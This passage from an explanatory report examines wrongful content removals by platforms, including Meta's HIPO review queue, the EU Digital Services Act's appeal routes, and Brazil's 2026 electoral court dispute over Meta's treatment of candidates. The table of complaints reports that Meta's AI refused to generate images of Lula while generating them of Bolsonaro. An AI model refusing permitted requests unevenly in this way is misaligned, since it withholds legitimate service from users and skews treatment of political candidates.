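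The comparison requires counting both the harmless posts and the mistakes in each group. It also requires a way to recognize organizers, which is risky because a platform that labels every activist's account creates a list that a government could demand. Labelling only the posts in an audit sample, and deleting the labels afterwards, gives less precise results but puts far fewer people in danger.

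### Rehearsing for a protest

Organizers announce most large protests in advance, and election dates are usually public, so a platform can test its systems beforehand. It can run the traffic from an earlier protest through its current rules without enforcing them, and see which accounts it would have suspended. On the invented platform whose burst limit wrongly suspended 100 of 500 organizing accounts, this test would have revealed the problem. Staff could then have raised the limit for the day or asked busy accounts to confirm what they were doing, although a higher limit would also have let through some of the 925 scrapers.

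A rehearsal should include the response to a mistake. Staff can suspend a trial account without warning the review team, then time how long the page takes to be restored and how long its administrators wait after that to get back in. Replays can't test how the system handles a new slogan, or an AI assistant that volunteers start using that month. The platform also has to repeat the test if it changes the model or the prompt.

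After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its election work. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs said that Meta still cited figures such as the number of ads stored or accounts removed, and had no public measure of how well its enforcement worked. One such measure would compare the number of harmless campaign accounts suspended in a rehearsal with the number suspended on the day.

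### Meta's queue for its own mistakes

Meta already has a system for finding wrongful removals, called High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO). It checks posts after they are removed, while cross-check can require extra review before removal. Software queues possible mistakes and ranks them by the sensitivity of the topic, how likely the removal is to be wrong, how many people would probably see the post, and who posted it. Reviewers work through the queue as time allows. Meta can also automatically restore a post that matches one reviewers have cleared.

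The newspaper's report about the Taliban entered this queue, but nobody reviewed it. Meta told the Oversight Board that other posts had higher scores and that its capacity in Urdu was limited. About 230 million people speak Urdu, but in mid-2022 fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers were working on HIPO, and they also had other tasks. Meta restored the post on 25 February, more than a month after removing it, and only because the Board had chosen the case. By then the page's administrator had spent several days under restrictions that Meta could not fully undo.

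The Board thought that a news report of public interest should have ranked higher. The newspaper claimed more than a million daily readers, but this post had only about 300 views, which may have lowered its score. A notice from a small union branch would probably score even lower, since few people outside the branch would see it. Ranking by reach makes sense if the aim is to correct the mistakes that the most people notice, but a strike notice can matter a lot to a branch's 80 members.

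Adding reviewers would shorten the queue but might not catch literal enforcement. HIPO looks for removals that broke Meta's rules, so its contracted reviewers would probably uphold a removal that followed an over-inclusive rule. The Board recommended more capacity in every language and a narrower definition of praise, but only the narrower definition would help with that problem.

After the breast cancer decision, Meta also improved how Instagram detects signs, including text in images, that a post is about the disease. According to the Board's 2024 paper, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts in 30 days in early 2023 that the software would previously have removed. The paper does not report how many of these the reviewers left up, so it could be anywhere from a few to nearly all of them. Similar work on strikes and protests would have to cover many more subjects and expressions.

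### The Digital Services Act

In the European Union, some of these safeguards are legal duties. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. This requirement comes closest in the Act to a duty to consider a rule's purpose, because a removal that prevents no harm is hard to defend as proportionate. Other articles require a platform to give reasons for a removal, disclose whether it used automation, and offer an appeal that is not decided by software alone.

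Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts, though its decision does not bind the platform. The Act gives these bodies up to 90 days in ordinary cases, so they can find that a platform misapplied its rule, but rarely in time to restore a notice for an event a few days away.

The published results mostly concern nudity and sexual health, not protest. The Capitol Forum's *EU Rules Aimed to Help Users Fight Platform Censorship* (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received more than 500 disputes over removals for nudity and sexual activity between April 2025 and March 2026. It had decided more than 200 and overturned the platform's decision in 48% of those. In the second half of 2025, Instagram removed posts tagged as nudity about 2.8 million times in the EU. The few users who complained presumably had the strongest cases or were the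 most persistent, so 48% is not a reliable estimate of how many such removals are mistakes.

People who know about the procedure may still be unable to use it. The head of The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity whose drawing of vulvar anatomy Instagram had removed, told The Capitol Forum that small organizations struggle to gather the evidence. Ana Ornelas, a sex educator in Berlin, considered complaining to the local media authority after Instagram deleted her account in April 2026. Instagram restored it within hours, disabled it again and then restored it after a second appeal, before any outside body had time to get involved.

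The European Commission has been investigating Meta's handling of complaints since April 2024. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that appeals on Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users give explanations or evidence. The Commission had not made a final decision by May 2026, but a decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

American Republicans often call the Act censorship. A Commission official replied that very large platforms made 99.9% of their moderation decisions in the second half of 2025 on their own initiative, and 0.1% after a notice from a person or public authority. This is good evidence that officials are not ordering most removals, but platforms may still remove some posts in advance because they fear a fine.

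### Two hours for a presidential campaign

Brazil's electoral court dealt with the problem of delay more directly in October 2026. The dispute began on 24 September, ten days before the first round of the presidential election, when Meta blocked the account that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign used to advertise on Facebook. *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno* (Luiz, 2026) reports that the campaign asked Meta to restore the account within six hours. Meta restored it the same day but gave no reason at first, according to *Meta desabilitou anúncios do perfil de Lula no Facebook* (Pordeus León, 2026). The Oversight Board's co-chairs later said that Meta had over-enforced its fraud rules and that a team of expert reviewers should have handled the case.

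Lula faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October. On 15 October his campaign accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro through its algorithms and AI tools, and by the next day the court had ordered equal treatment. ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil after electoral court* (2026), an Associated Press story, sets out the two sides:

| Complaint or incident | Meta's answer |
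| --- | --- |
| View counts froze on Instagram videos | A fault affected more than 100 countries, and people could still see the videos |
| The campaign had trouble turning posts into ads | A worldwide fault disrupted one tool for a day |
| Meta's AI refused to make images of Lula but made them of Bolsonaro | A gap in its filters, which Meta closed for Bolsonaro a day later |
| Instagram and WhatsApp recommended Bolsonaro's channels, which the court had ruled illegal | No answer in that statement |

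Leaked messages reported by the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo partly support each account. Meta employees acknowledged in the messages that Lula's campaign could not promote some posts, and engineers blamed system failures. Both campaigns had complained to the court about their treatment, according to Público's *El Tribunal Electoral de Brasil da 24 horas a Meta para garantizar* (2026).

The court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the candidates equally, after the company missed an earlier 72-hour deadline. MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court it treats* (2026) reports that failure would double a daily fine from 500,000 to one million reais, or about $200,000. On 20 October Meta told the court that a person would now review any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, according to Savarese's *Meta tells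 Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) reports that the court had ordered this review, so Meta may only have been announcing its compliance.

A court can easily check a deadline backed by a fine, because it needs only the times of each block and review. But the promise covers the speed of the review, not the quality of the decision. A reviewer could look at a blocked account within two hours and keep it blocked because it matches the wording of a fraud rule.

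The limit might not have helped in the cases that led to it. *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026) reports that Meta admitted shutting down Lula's ads for one hour, which is already under the two-hour limit. Meta also said that about 70% of its measures against Lula's accounts had followed court orders, and a review of automatic blocks would presumably leave those in place.

The promise also protects only the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns. Two days after Meta's response, Morales (2026) reported in *Brazil Newspaper Asks Court to Stop Meta* that the newspaper Estadão had lost 31 posts on Instagram and had asked the court to stop Meta from deleting its election coverage.

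According to EconoTimes, Meta said that complying with a restriction on election advertising in Brazil had prevented some non-governmental organizations and news outlets from running ads on social issues until after the runoff. Meta's systems could not separate election ads, as Brazil defines them, from a broader category of advertising, so they blocked ads that the restriction was not meant to cover. A reviewer who checked only whether an ad belonged to the broader category would have approved every block.
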